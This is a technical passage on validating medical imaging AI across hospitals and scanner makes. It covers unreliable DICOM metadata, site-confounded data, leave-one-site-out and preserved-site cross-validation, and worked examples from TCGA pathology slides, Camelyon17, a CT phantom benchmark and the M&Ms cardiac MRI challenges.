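Even a field that hospitals fill in routinely can be unreliable. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) examined X-rays from 39 centres in seven countries. The series description, a free-text field, gave the view in only 12,580 of 22,274 files (56.5%). In 364 of those 12,580, a developer relying on the description would have labelled a lateral X-ray as frontal.

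In *Large-Scale Integration of DICOM Metadata into HL7-FHIR for Medical Research*, Iancu, Bauer and colleagues (2025) processed over 150,000 routine studies from one German university hospital. The body part was missing from 24% of the image series. The field for left or right was empty in 46% of knee series and 88% of hand series, where the side matters.

Missing values like these are often concentrated in particular departments or hospitals. None of the hospital's angiography series had the body part recorded, mainly because of limitations in the system. Deleting every scan with a missing field could remove a whole department or hospital from the test, so it is safer to keep these scans and record the value as "unknown".

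Software can check whether a header follows the DICOM standard, but a header can follow the standard and still be wrong. *MIMIC-CXR* (2019) used one such program and also had to remove pelvic and abdominal X-rays that were filed as chest images.

Missing metadata can sometimes be recovered from the image itself. *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification* describes a network that identifies the view and rotation of a chest X-ray with an AUROC of 1.00, and another that identifies the body part with an AUROC above 0.99. No comparable network can identify a hospital with confidence if that hospital was absent from its training data.

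### What de-identification removes

Before sharing images, hospitals usually have to remove anything that identifies a patient, and this often removes the hospital's identity too. The Basic Profile, the default procedure in NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2026b* (2026), requires software to remove or replace the institution's name, the station name, the serial number, the protocol name, the series description, the contrast agent and the names of the doctors who read the scan. The software must also remove private fields, which manufacturers use for their own data, and blank the description of how a laboratory prepared a specimen.

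The default procedure leaves the manufacturer, model and software version in the headers, so a dataset can still support a test on an unseen make of scanner. But the headers no longer show which hospital each scan came from, so researchers who want to test on an unseen hospital need to get that information elsewhere.

The standard has options for retaining the identity of the device or the institution, though NEMA warns that keeping more information can raise the risk of re-identification. Public datasets differ in what they keep:

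- *A radiogenomic dataset of non-small cell lung cancer* used the option that retains device identity.
- *A large open access dataset of brain metastasis 3D segmentations on MRI* used the Basic Profile with three other options, none of which retains the device or the institution.
- *Matched computed tomography segmentation and demographic data for oropharyngeal cancer radiomics challenges* replaced even the manufacturer, which the Basic Profile would have left alone.

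Codes are a good compromise, because a tester needs to know whether two scans came from the same hospital, but not which hospital. People preparing a dataset should therefore build the inventory first and replace names with codes afterwards. *Bridging Huntington's disease research with big data science* describes a collection of brain scans in which an arbitrary letter replaces each institution's name, and the serial numbers are recoded too. *An 11,000-Study Open-Access Dataset of Longitudinal Magnetic Resonance Images of Brain Metastases* (2025) comes with a spreadsheet of acquisition details for every scan, drawn from fields that include site, vendor, model and field strength.

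Many public datasets provide much less information about where their images came from. In *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness*, Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues (2025) reviewed 458 tasks from competitions held between 2018 and 2023. Researchers often reuse the data from these competitions as benchmarks. The review found no information on the acquisition device for 43% of the tasks, and only 19% had a sufficient description of how the organisers split the data. Changing the file format can also remove acquisition details, as when the NIH released ChestX-ray14 as PNG files, which have no DICOM header.

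### Proposals for documenting datasets

*MS-DKC* (Khan, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) proposes making this record standard, with a "knowledge card" for every dataset used in segmentation, the task of outlining structures in an image. Required entries include variation between scanners and sites. The card also records the source, method and level of confidence for each entry, so a reader can tell whether an image's view was read from the header or predicted by a network.

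The card then links entries to risks, and risks to tests. It links variation in the scanner, protocol, stain or institution to a risk Khan and colleagues call domain fragility, and recommends separate results for subgroups, calibration checks and stronger external validation. People make these links using judgement rather than a formula. The experiments in *MS-DKC* use three datasets to study the choice of models, thresholds and metrics, so they don't show whether a card would have predicted failure at a new hospital.

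VIDS, which comes from a company, relies on software that checks datasets against 21 rules. Some require a metadata file for each image and, at the stricter of two levels, a file listing the training, validation and test sets. Muthu and Shalen scored four well-known public datasets against 22 criteria of their own, and the datasets met between 20% and 39% of them. Many of the criteria concern who labelled the images and how, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a dataset's scanner records are poor.

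A dataset can also pass the checks without having a suitable split. The 100-patient CT dataset passes all 21 rules with its patients split at random, although LIDC-IDRI drew on seven institutions. Muthu and Shalen acknowledge that VIDS enforces documentation, not quality.

### Deciding what counts as one site

The institution field is a poor way to tell sites apart. NEMA defines it as the institution where the equipment is located, so if Hospital B sends its patients to Hospital A for MRI, their scans will carry A's name. A merger can also leave one hospital with two names in the archive. If the same serial number appears under two institution names, the hospitals may share a scanner, or the scanner may have moved.

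If the same radiologists read scans for both A and B, their habits affect the labels at both hospitals. A model trained at A learns those habits, so a test at B can't show how well it would agree with other readers. A shared reporting system can have a similar effect when the labels come from written reports, because both hospitals may use the same templates.

If the claim is about hospitals with no connection to the training data, a hospital that shares scanners, readers or a reporting system with a training hospital should count as part of the same site. Merging two linked hospitals leaves fewer sites to test on, but treating them as separate can overstate how well the model would perform elsewhere.

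It is best to record the patient's own hospital, the scanner's location, the reading group and the reporting system in separate columns. Pathology needs one column for the laboratory that stained the slide and another for the laboratory that scanned it. The developers can then regroup the sites if the claim changes.

### Cross-tabulating site, scanner and label

The third step is to count patients by site, scanner and label. Suppose the developers of the nodule model have CT scans of 2,000 patients, taken at four hospitals on three makes of scanner. Each cell of the table gives the number of patients with nodules out of all patients in that group.

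| Hospital | Make P | Make Q | Make R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 of 400 (15%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | – |
| B | – | 72 of 600 (12%) | – |
| C | 90 of 500 (18%) | – | – |
| D | – | – | 270 of 300 (90%) |

A dash marks an *empty cell*, a combination with no patients. Some empty cells are normal because most hospitals don't own every make of scanner. Hospital D is a problem because it has the only make R scanner and sends mostly patients with nodules. Its one filled cell is *confounded*, meaning that the hospital, the scanner and the high disease rate always occur together, so analysts can't separate their effects from this data.

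The developers can still compare makes P and Q within hospital A, which has both makes and the same nodule rate on each. They should first check that A doesn't send sicker patients to one of its scanners, as Mount Sinai did with its portable X-ray machines. They can also compare hospitals A and C on make P, or A and B on make Q.

Only hospital D has scanners of make R, and it has no other make. If the developers train on some patients from A, B and C, and the model does worse at D than on new patients from those hospitals, the cause could be D's scanner, its patients or its labels. Statistical adjustment cannot separate these causes without further assumptions. The estimate of specificity at D is also imprecise, because D's data include only 30 patients without nodules. If the model correctly clears 27 of them, its measured specificity is 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere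 from 74% to 97%.

Putting D's patients in both the training and test sets would create the same kind of shortcut as a mixed split of two hospitals with different disease rates. A model that could only recognise make R scans could reach an AUROC of about 0.75 without being able to detect nodules. Using all of D's patients for training would keep this shortcut from inflating the test result, but would leave no make R scans to test on.

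The same kind of table can compare sites with protocols or with the source of the labels. Adding one field at a time is easier, because four hospitals, three scanner makes and two reconstruction kernels produce 24 cells before counting labels. For many public datasets, the table would have only one row. The competition data that Reinke and colleagues reviewed came from a median of one centre and two devices per task, so much of it can't show how a model performs at another centre.

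Adding more Hospital D patients without nodules would weaken the shortcut and make the specificity estimate more precise, but all of D's scans would still come from make R, and all make R scans from D. To separate the effect of the scanner from that of the hospital, the developers need scans from make R at another hospital or from another make at D. If they can get neither, they can limit the claim to makes P and Q and report D's result separately, as evidence about one hospital with one make of scanner.

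## Splitting by site

Once the inventory shows where each image came from, developers can divide the data so that no hospital supplies images for both training and testing. A model that has learned to recognise the training hospitals then gains no advantage on the test.

*Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), a tutorial on test design, advises developers to decide first what will be new when the model is in use, such as a patient, a device or a hospital, and then to hold out whole units of that kind. Repeating the split doesn't correct for holding out the wrong unit. A hundred random splits that mix hospitals may all give nearly the same score, but each measures performance on new patients at hospitals already in the training data.

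Developers can hold out whole hospitals by using a fixed set of test hospitals, leave-one-site-out cross-validation or preserved-site cross-validation. To compare these designs, suppose six hospitals contribute 1,500 patients, of whom 300 have the disease.

| Hospital | Patients | With the disease | Disease rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 60 | 15% |
| B | 300 | 80 | 27% |
| C | 250 | 60 | 24% |
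| D | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| E | 250 | 40 | 16% |
| F | 100 | 40 | 40% |

Patients at F are four times as likely to have the disease as patients at D, so in a mixed split a model could raise its score a lot by recognising images from either hospital.

### A fixed set of held-out hospitals

The developers choose the test hospitals before training, train the model on the others, and test it once. If they hold out hospitals E and F, they have 1,150 patients for training and 350 for testing, including 80 with the disease. They can set aside another hospital, such as D, for validation, so that they can choose between versions of the model without using the test data.

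A single split by site takes only one training run, apart from any tuning. It also tests the model that the developers plan to release. Cross-validation tests several models, each trained on part of the data, and the developers then usually release another model trained on all of it.

However, the result applies only to E and F. If those two happen to be easy, the result will overstate performance, and the developers will have no way of telling. Before they see any results, they should therefore pick test hospitals that fit the claim.

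### Leave-one-site-out

To split by site, developers with data from six hospitals train on five, test on the sixth, and repeat until they have tested on all six. This takes six training runs and gives a separate result for each hospital. Each AUROC is calculated within a single hospital, which avoids the inflation seen in the pooled pneumonia scores from NIH and Mount Sinai.

The average of the six results estimates how well the same training method would work at a similar seventh hospital. It may be slightly pessimistic, because each model trains on 1,100 to 1,400 patients and the final model would train on all 1,500. Baygin and colleagues warn that uncertainty is very high when there are few centres. Results for single hospitals can also be imprecise. Hospital D has only 20 diseased patients, so each missed case lowers sensitivity there by five percentage points.

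Tuning multiplies the number of training runs. The developers should choose the model's settings again in each round, using only that round's training hospitals, which means running a second cross-validation inside the first. Baygin and colleagues give the number of training runs for this nested design as K × (J × S + 1), where K is the number of test rounds, J the number of inner folds and S the number of settings to compare. Six test rounds, five inner folds and ten settings require 6 × (5 × 10 + 1) = 306 runs.

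If a dataset has dozens of sites and many are tiny, developers can hold out only the larger ones. *Cancer drug sensitivity prediction from routine histology images* did this with breast cancer slides from a public collection. The study held out eight sites in turn, each with at least 5% of the samples, trained on all the other sites, and averaged the eight results. This average doesn't measure performance at the smaller sites, which were used only for training.

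### Preserved-site cross-validation

Small hospitals can also share a fold. In preserved-site cross-validation, each fold consists of several whole hospitals, and the developers group them so that all folds have similar numbers of patients with the disease and similar numbers without it. With three folds, the example needs three training runs.

Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, proposed this design along with a formula for choosing the groups. For each fold and each class (here, diseased or healthy), they count the patients and subtract an equal share, which is the dataset's total for that class divided by the number of folds. They then square these differences and add them up:

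Error = Σ (n(c,f) − N(f)/k)²

The sum covers every fold c and class f, where n(c,f) is the number of class f patients in fold c, N(f) is the number of class f patients in the whole dataset, and k is the number of folds. Each site must belong to exactly one fold, and the best assignment has the smallest error.

In the example, an equal share is 500 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. The table compares two ways of pairing the hospitals. For each fold, it lists the number of patients, then the number who have the disease.

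| Pairing | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+F, B+D, C+E | 500/100 | 500/100 | 500/100 | 0 |
| A+B, C+D, E+F (alphabetical) | 700/140 | 450/80 | 350/80 | 45,800 |

For the alphabetical pairing, the diseased patients contribute 40² + 20² + 20² = 2,400 to the error. The healthy patients number 560, 370 and 270, so they contribute 160² + 30² + 130² = 43,400. The disease rates in these folds are fairly close, between 18% and 23%, and most of the error comes from the folds' unequal sizes. Testing on A and B would leave only 800 patients for training, while testing on E and F would leave 1,150, so if the model did worse on A and B, the smaller training set could be the reason.

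A computer can try all 90 ways of dividing six hospitals into three groups, but for 30 hospitals there are over 34 trillion. Howard and colleagues used an optimisation program called CPLEX to find the best assignment, and they have published their code.

The formula works with counts, so it gives little weight to a rare disease. Suppose an equal share is 10 diseased and 990 healthy patients. A fold with no diseased patients adds 100 to the error for the diseased class, and a fold with 1,000 healthy patients adds 100 to the error for the healthy class. The ten extra healthy patients hardly matter, but sensitivity can't be measured in a fold with no diseased patients. When the disease is rare, developers should check the number of diseased patients in each fold rather than rely on the total error.

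| Design | What it estimates | Training runs for six hospitals, without tuning | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed held-out hospitals | How well one finished model works at those hospitals | 1 | Training is expensive, or the developers need a final test of the model they will release |
| Leave-one-site-out | How well a training method works at each hospital in turn | 6 | There are a handful of hospitals, each with enough patients of both classes |
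| Preserved-site cross-validation | How well a training method works at new hospitals on average | 3, with three folds | There are many hospitals, some too small to test on alone |

Developers can also combine these designs, using preserved-site cross-validation while they build the model and holding out two or three hospitals for a final test.

### The effect on cancer slides

Howard and colleagues used preserved-site cross-validation to measure how much pathology models depended on site signatures. They studied over 3,000 patients with six types of cancer, using data from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of more than 20,000 digital slides from many institutions.

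The conditions for a shortcut were all present. Patients differed between sites in age, ancestry, cancer stage and survival. For instance, only two of the larger contributors of breast cancer slides had a majority of patients whose disease had progressed within three years. The sites were also easy to recognise. Across six cancers, a network trained to identify the site that submitted a slide had an average AUROC ranging from 0.964 for one type of lung cancer to 0.998 for one type of kidney cancer. A network that used only patients' clinical details averaged 0.623, so most of the site signature must lie in the images.

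Differences in staining seem to explain much of a network's ability to recognise the site. Laboratories often use software to make the colours of their slides more alike, but the average AUROC for recognising the site stayed above 0.85 with every such method Howard and colleagues tried. They also ran a simulation with slides from a single hospital, raising the hue, saturation and brightness of some by up to 5%. When all the target slides had this change, a network could pick them out perfectly, and its AUROC was still at least 0.934 after colour correction.

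For the main experiment, they trained networks to predict 58 features from the slides, including mutations, tumour type, survival and ancestry. They did this once with standard three-fold cross-validation, which mixes the sites, and once with preserved-site cross-validation, which keeps each site whole. AUROC was 0.069 lower on average with preserved-site cross-validation. Of the 56 features that the networks could predict under the mixed split, 51 had a lower AUROC under the preserved-site split, and 20 were no longer predicted significantly better than chance.

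| Feature | Cancer | AUROC, sites mixed | AUROC, sites preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Ancestry | Lung (squamous cell) | 0.789 | 0.504 |
| Ancestry | Colorectal | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| RHOA mutation | Head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| RNF43 mutation | Colorectal | 0.688 | 0.494 |
| Three-year survival without progression | Lung (squamous cell) | 0.589 | 0.485 |

The largest fall was for ancestry in breast cancer. Most patients had European ancestry at most sites, but at the University of Chicago most had African ancestry. A model that had learned to associate Chicago's staining with African ancestry should therefore make more mistakes about the European patients there. The model trained on mixed sites wrongly predicted African ancestry more often than the model trained with sites preserved, although this check involved only 20 patients, three of them European.

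Predictions of features that a pathologist can see in the tissue held up much better. Performance did not differ for tumour grade in head and neck cancer or HER2 status in breast cancer, and barely differed for grade in kidney cancer or for telling lobular from ductal breast cancer. Most of the mutations that the group had predicted accurately in earlier work also remained predictable, including TP53 in three cancer types.

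Both splits test the same patients, so the falls can't be due to a harder set of test cases. Chance may have contributed, since some mutations were rare and some features were barely predictable to begin with. Howard and colleagues point out that, besides staining, differences between sites in scanning, tissue preparation or patients could account for some of the falls.

They also warn that the method can hide a real association if it is present at only one site. Suppose a mutation produces a visible change in the tissue, but only in a group of patients who all attend Hospital B. When B is in the test fold, the model has never seen the change, and when B is in training, no test patient has it. The mutation will therefore look undetectable. More data from B would not help, but data from a second hospital that treats similar patients would.

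TCGA splits that put the same sites in both training and test sets are still common. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* compared eight training collections with four test sets, all used for models that answer questions about slides. In WSI-VQA, a widely used pair, the training and test sets have no patients in common, but every site in the test set also appears in training. Only one of the eight training collections shared no patients with any test set, and it still included about a tenth of the sites in three of them.

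### Camelyon17 in the WILDS benchmark

*WILDS* (2020) introduced a set of benchmarks for testing models on unfamiliar data. One of them, based on a competition called Camelyon17, is a widely used example of a fixed split by hospital. The task is to tell whether a small patch of lymph node tissue contains breast cancer that has spread. The patches come from 50 slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The original competition had slides from all five hospitals in both its training and test sets, whereas the benchmark keeps the test hospital apart:

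| Part | Hospitals | Slides | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 3 | 30 | 302,436 |
| Validation at the training hospitals | the same 3 | the same 30 | 33,560 |
| Validation at a new hospital | 1 | 10 | 34,904 |
| Test at another new hospital | 1 | 10 | 85,054 |

Half the patches in each part contain tumour. The test patches come from the hospital whose patches looked most distinctive, a choice meant to make the test hard.

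The baseline was DenseNet-121, a standard network, trained from scratch. Its accuracy was 93.2% at the training hospitals, 84.9% at the validation hospital and 70.3% at the test hospital. Three training methods intended to make models more robust did no better at the test hospital, with accuracies of 59.5% to 68.4%.

The 93.2% figure probably overstates how well the network would do on new patients at the training hospitals, because the validation patches come from the same slides as the training patches. Each patch is 96 pixels wide and neighbouring patches start 32 pixels apart, so some validation patches may overlap training patches. Part of the 23-point gap may therefore be due to new slides rather than a new hospital.

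A second experiment gives better evidence that the hospital matters. The researchers moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. Both tests used the same patches, so the difficulty of the patches alone can't explain the lower accuracy.

The results also varied widely across ten training runs that differed only in their random starting point, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points at the test hospital and 3.1 at the validation hospital. A single run could easily have made the network look much better or worse. *WILDS* asks researchers to submit ten runs for this task, and warns that testing at one new hospital may not be enough because the two held-out hospitals differed so much.

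Networks trained from scratch still perform poorly on this split. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) repeated the baseline with slightly different settings and got 96.6% at the training hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% at the two held-out hospitals.

Models that build on a foundation model can now do far better. Zheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology*, used Phikon, a foundation model pretrained on about 40 million pathology images, to turn each patch into a list of numbers. They then trained several classifiers on those numbers and compared them with two networks trained from scratch. Two of the classifiers were Gaussian processes, a statistical method that bases each prediction on how similar a new case is to the labelled ones. These are the results at the test hospital:

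| Classifier | Input | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (ViT-S) | Patches, from scratch | 54.8% | 0.651 |
| U-Net | Patches, from scratch | 81.7% | 0.893 |
| Small neural network | Phikon features | 81.1% | 0.956 |
| Gaussian process, usual approximation | Phikon features | 84.8% | 0.994 |
| Gaussian process, new sampling method | Phikon features | 97.3% | 0.992 |

All three classifiers that used Phikon ranked the patches well, but the accuracy of two of them was only slightly below the U-Net's or at most a few points above it. The two Gaussian processes had almost the same AUROC, but at a threshold of 0.5 the usual version missed 30% of tumour patches and the new one missed 3%. The remaining problem was therefore mostly calibration. The comparison with the neural networks is rough because Zheng and colleagues trained each network only once.

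Testing at one hospital gives only one result, but the same slides can give many more. In *PRISM*, Koyun (2026) trained a simple classifier on patches from each of the five hospitals and tested it on patches from each of the other four, which gave 20 pairs for each of eight pretrained models. The models' average AUROC ranged from 0.885 for CLIP, a general-purpose model, to 0.996 for Virchow2, which was designed for pathology. Calibration depended more on the test hospital than on the training hospital.

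Scores on this task are now too high to distinguish the best pathology models well, even though such models can still encode which hospital a slide came from. The task is also easier than clinical work. Its patches are evenly balanced between tumour and normal tissue, whereas a pathologist needs an answer about a patient, which may depend on finding one small tumour among thousands of normal patches.

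### Datasets that do not divide well

A single large site can make balanced folds impossible. If Hospital A in the earlier example had 2,000 patients instead of 400, any fold that contained it would have at least 65% of the data, and the model tested on A would train on only 1,100 patients. Howard and colleagues had this problem when detecting microsatellite instability, a genetic feature of colorectal cancer. One organisation had supplied most of the patients whose status was known, so one fold contained over three-quarters of them. The model could still detect the feature, but in general a poor score on such a fold could result from the small training set as easily as from the new hospital. It is better to report the large site's result separately, or to keep that site in training and test on the others.

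Sites that contribute only one class cause a different problem. Suppose Hospital G sends only diseased patients and Hospital H only healthy ones. Leave-one-site-out can measure sensitivity at G and specificity at H, but it can't produce an AUROC for either. Putting G and H in the same fold may satisfy the balancing formula, but every comparison between a diseased and a healthy patient is then also a comparison between two hospitals. A model that gives brighter images higher scores could have an AUROC near 1 or near 0, depending on which hospital's images are brighter. Using G and H only for training avoids this, but the model may then learn the same kind of shortcut as the COVID-19 detectors. If the developers can't get healthy patients from G and diseased patients from H, it may be safer to leave both hospitals out.

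Too few sites limit every design. With two hospitals, each round trains on one and tests on the other, so the results describe models trained at a single hospital. Fewer sites also leave fewer ways to balance the folds. Howard and colleagues balanced the folds perfectly for 32 of their 58 features. For seven features, some fold was off by more than ten patients in a class, and all seven were in colorectal cancer, where fewer sites had contributed. Having too few slides causes a similar problem within a hospital. Koyun also wanted to measure performance at the training hospitals, but Camelyon17 has only ten slides from each. Keeping each slide's patches together would have made the share of tumour patches range from 0.1% to 83% across different parts of the data. Koyun instead split the patches at random and treats the results as an upper limit.

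A split can also fail because the site labels don't correspond to separate institutions. TCGA gives every slide a code for its source, but several codes can belong to one institution. *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology* (2026) found that 395 of the codes in its development data belonged to only 147 named institutions. Splitting by code could therefore put the same institution in both training and test sets. The study also tested on slides from a separate collection, but could not reliably match that collection's site labels to TCGA's. It therefore describes this part of its test as external without claiming that the hospitals were new.

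Even a correct split by hospital may leave the scanner type unchanged. According to *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026), three of the five Camelyon17 hospitals use the same type of scanner, and the other two each use a different type. Training a model at one of those three hospitals and testing it at another changes the patients and the staining, but not the type of scanner.

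## Splitting by scanner

A new hospital may own a type of scanner that is already in the training data, as in the Camelyon17 example, and one hospital may own several makes. Developers therefore have to split the data by scanner as well as by hospital to claim that a model works on unfamiliar scanners.

The 13 Swiss scanners used in *A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization* (Amirian, Bach and colleagues, 2025) show how the two splits differ. The scanners were at eight institutions, and each scanned the same CT phantom, an artificial body that stands in for a patient.

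| Institution | Scanners |
|---|---|
| A | Siemens Definition Edge, Siemens Definition Flash |
| B | Siemens X.Cite, Siemens Edge Plus |
| C | Philips Brilliance iCT |
| D | GE Revolution Evo |
| E | GE Revolution Apex, Toshiba Aquilion Prime SP |
| F | GE BrightSpeed |
| G | Siemens Definition Edge, Siemens Definition Flash |
| H | Philips Brilliance CT 64, Toshiba Aquilion CXL |

If each institution had instead supplied scans of its own patients, holding out A would test a model at a new hospital but not on new equipment, because G has the same two Siemens scanners. Holding out only E's GE scanner would test the model on new equipment, but the training set would still include scans from the same hospital, taken on its Toshiba scanner.

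Testing on both a new hospital and a new scanner make leaves less data for training. To hold out Philips, the developers would test on the Philips scans from C and H and would also have to drop H's Toshiba scans from training, leaving ten scanners to train on. Siemens is simpler to hold out because A, B and G have no other make, but that leaves only seven scanners.

### Choosing what to hold out

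*Leave-one-scanner-out* works like leave-one-site-out, but each round holds out a single scanner. The Swiss collection needs 13 rounds. The test is less demanding than its name suggests, because every make has at least two scanners, so the training data always include another scanner of the same make. In four rounds, they also include a scanner of the same model.

Scanners from the same manufacturer share processing software and tend to produce similar images. When Amirian and colleagues plotted numerical features of the phantom scans, the scans clustered by manufacturer, and they warn that this similarity can bias a test. The average over 13 rounds also depends heavily on Siemens, which accounts for six rounds, compared with two each for Philips and Toshiba.

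Manufacturer is only a rough guide to how similar two scanners are. Amirian and colleagues also compared the scans point by point in Hounsfield units, the scale for CT density. The typical difference was 67 units between the two Siemens scanners at B, but only 29 between B's Siemens X.Cite and H's Philips scanner. Repeat scans on the same machine differed by 7 to 11 units. These figures cover the whole phantom, including the lungs, so they may not reflect differences within the liver. *Assessing variations in 3D image quality in chest CT* likewise notes that technology and site practices can make image quality vary significantly between scanners from the same manufacturer.

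In *leave-one-manufacturer-out* testing, developers hold out all scanners from one manufacturer at a time, which takes four rounds for the Swiss collection. This is the right design for a claim about unfamiliar makes. However, the training sets range from seven scanners when they hold out Siemens to 11 when they hold out Philips or Toshiba. Training on seven scanners in every round would make the four results easier to compare.

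The manufacturer's name in the header can make similar scanners look unrelated. Canon bought Toshiba's medical imaging business in 2016, so developers who train on older Toshiba scanners and hold out Canon may be testing on scanners similar to those they trained on.

An upgrade to a scanner's software can also change its images. To test for this, developers can train on scans from before the upgrade and test on scans from after it. Patients and staff may change over the same period, so a second scanner that still runs the old version makes a useful comparison. If AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.84 on the upgraded scanner, and from 0.90 to 0.88 on the other over the same months, the upgrade probably explains about 0.04 of the fall. A hospital that has kept the raw CT data may be able to process the same scans with both versions, which removes the difference in patients.

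### One phantom, 13 scanners

Amirian and colleagues compared leave-one-scanner-out with ordinary 10-fold cross-validation. They used a phantom made of paper printed with iodine ink to reproduce a patient's CT scan. Its liver has six marked regions: two cysts, a metastasis, a haemangioma (a benign growth of blood vessels) and two areas of normal tissue. The task was to classify small patches of the scan as one of these four tissue types. All 13 scanners used nearly the same protocol and the same radiation dose.

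The team described each patch in three ways: with radiomics (hand-designed measurements of brightness and texture), with features from a small neural network, and with features from SwinUNETR, a larger network pretrained on CT scans. A simple classifier then predicted the tissue type. The table shows its accuracy on scanners not used in training.

| Features | Trained on 1 scanner | Trained on 12 scanners |
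|---|---|---|
| Radiomics | 92.0% | 98.6% |
| Small network | 94.9% | 99.8% |
| SwinUNETR | 81.9% | 98.5% |

In the 10-fold version, every scanner contributed to both training and test sets. Accuracy was higher than with leave-one-scanner-out, most clearly for SwinUNETR, which rose from 98.5% to 99.8%, cutting its error rate from 1.5% to 0.2%. Each machine had scanned the phantom about ten times with identical settings, so a random split would put a close copy of nearly every test scan in the training set.

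The high accuracy on unseen scanners is weak evidence that a clinical model would do as well. Every scan shows the same phantom, and the patches came from the same places in it each time, so the classifier was never tested on a new liver. Amirian and colleagues also converted all the scans to the same voxel size, which removed one difference between scanners, and they describe the task as limited in complexity. Another scanner of the same make was available in every 12-scanner round, so the experiment does not show how the classifier would do on an unfamiliar make.

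SwinUNETR's accuracy was almost 17 points lower when it was trained on one scanner than when it was trained on 12. With only one training scanner, the test scanner would usually be of another make, so the drop gives some idea of how difficult it is to handle a new make. But SwinUNETR also had far fewer scans to learn from, so the lack of variety may explain only part of the drop.

### Training on one make and testing on another

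Guo and colleagues tested models on real patients' scans from manufacturers absent from the training data, using seven public datasets of CT, MRI and X-ray images. They divided each dataset into two groups by manufacturer, such as GE and Siemens, or GE and all others. Within each group, they assigned two-thirds of the patients to training, one-sixth to validation and one-sixth to testing. They trained one model per group, tested each model on both groups, and repeated the process ten times with different random seeds.

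In 11 of 14 comparisons, the model did worse on images from the other make of scanner. AUROC fell by an average of 0.097 for MRI, 0.067 for X-ray and 0.02 for CT. Guo and colleagues suggest that the drop was smallest for CT because its settings are more standardised. The table shows the change in AUROC for six of the datasets.

| Task | Makes | Trained on first make | Trained on second make | Average |
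|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate tumour, MRI | Siemens, others | −0.286 | −0.035 | −0.16 |
| Breast cancer stage, MRI | GE, Siemens | −0.072 | +0.005 | −0.03 |
| Enlarged heart, X-ray | Two unnamed makes | −0.018 | −0.116 | −0.07 |
| Lung nodule malignancy, CT | GE, others | −0.032 | −0.048 | −0.04 |
| Head and neck tumour, CT | GE, others | −0.018 | −0.015 | −0.02 |
| HPV status of throat cancer, CT | GE, Toshiba | +0.002 | +0.013 | +0.01 |

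Each change in score compares two groups of patients, and one group may be easier. In the breast dataset, both models scored higher on the GE patients, so the model trained on GE appeared to lose a lot when tested on Siemens patients, and the model trained on Siemens appeared to gain slightly when tested on GE patients. Averaging the two changes cancels out this difference in difficulty and leaves a fall of about 0.03.

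The contrast between MRI and CT depends heavily on one prostate model, trained on Siemens scans, whose score fell from 0.791 to 0.505, no better than chance. Across the other three MRI tests, the average fall was 0.03, much closer to the CT average than to the reported MRI average. The prostate scans also came from three Dutch centres, so some of the loss may reflect a change of hospital rather than scanner make. The X-ray average comes from a single Brazilian dataset. The experiment therefore supports testing on other scanner makes for MRI, CT and X-ray, but its ranking of the three is tentative.

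These were conventional networks trained on scans from one make of scanner, and models with broader training may generalize better. AuntMinnieEurope's *Making data speak the same language* (2026) describes a foundation model trained on 20,000 abdominal CT scans with radiology reports and diagnostic codes. One of its four external test sites used only Canon scanners, and the training data included no Canon scans. Performance held up for both common and rare findings, although the article gives no figures.

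### The M&Ms heart challenges

The 2020 M&Ms (Multi-Centre, Multi-Vendor and Multi-Disease) challenge deliberately held out one make of scanner. Competitors built models to outline the heart's two ventricles and the muscle around the left one on MRI. *Studying Robustness of Semantic Segmentation under Domain Shift in cardiac MRI* (2020) names the four makes in the challenge, and *Disentangled Representations for Domain-generalized Cardiac Segmentation* (2020) gives the number of patients scanned with each.

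| Make | Training patients | Test patients |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 75, with outlines | 50 |
| Philips | 75, with outlines | 50 |
| GE | 25, without outlines | 50 |
| Canon | None | 50 |

Competitors could train on GE images, but without outlines to learn from, so only the Canon results come from a make whose images were entirely absent from training. Twenty test patients per make were used for validation, leaving 30 per make for the final ranking. Diseases may also have been unevenly spread across the makes, so a low score on Canon scans could partly reflect differences in the patients.

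Fourteen teams took part. Varying the brightness and contrast of the training images proved important, and the organisers concluded that performance on unseen scanner makes and new protocols still needed more research. The developers of the first-ranked model later applied it to scans of 29,908 people in *Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging in the German National Cohort (NAKO)*.

Researchers still test new models on these data, but they often pool the results from different scanner makes. *PULSE* (2025), for example, reports a Dice score of 74.8% on M&Ms for a model that had not been retrained for that dataset. This is evidence that the model transfers to another dataset, but a single score for all the makes can't show whether it did worse on Canon scanners than on Siemens ones.

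The next edition, M&Ms-2 in 2021, focused on the right side of the heart. According to *Multi-view Cardiac Image Segmentation via Trans-Dimensional Priors* (2024), it covered 360 patients from three Spanish centres, scanned on nine Siemens, GE and Philips machines. Its validation and test sets included diseases absent from the training set. A model could therefore score poorly because of an unfamiliar disease rather than an unfamiliar scanner.

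The two editions also share patients, so the training data from one may include patients who appear in the other. *Federated nnU-Net for privacy-preserving medical image segmentation* merged the collections and used the anonymised patient codes to remove duplicates, which left 543 unique scans.

### Scanning the same patient or slide twice

All of these tests on patients compare different people on different scanners. In a *paired design*, researchers scan the same patient, slide or phantom on several devices, so any difference in the results must come from the imaging rather than the anatomy or disease.

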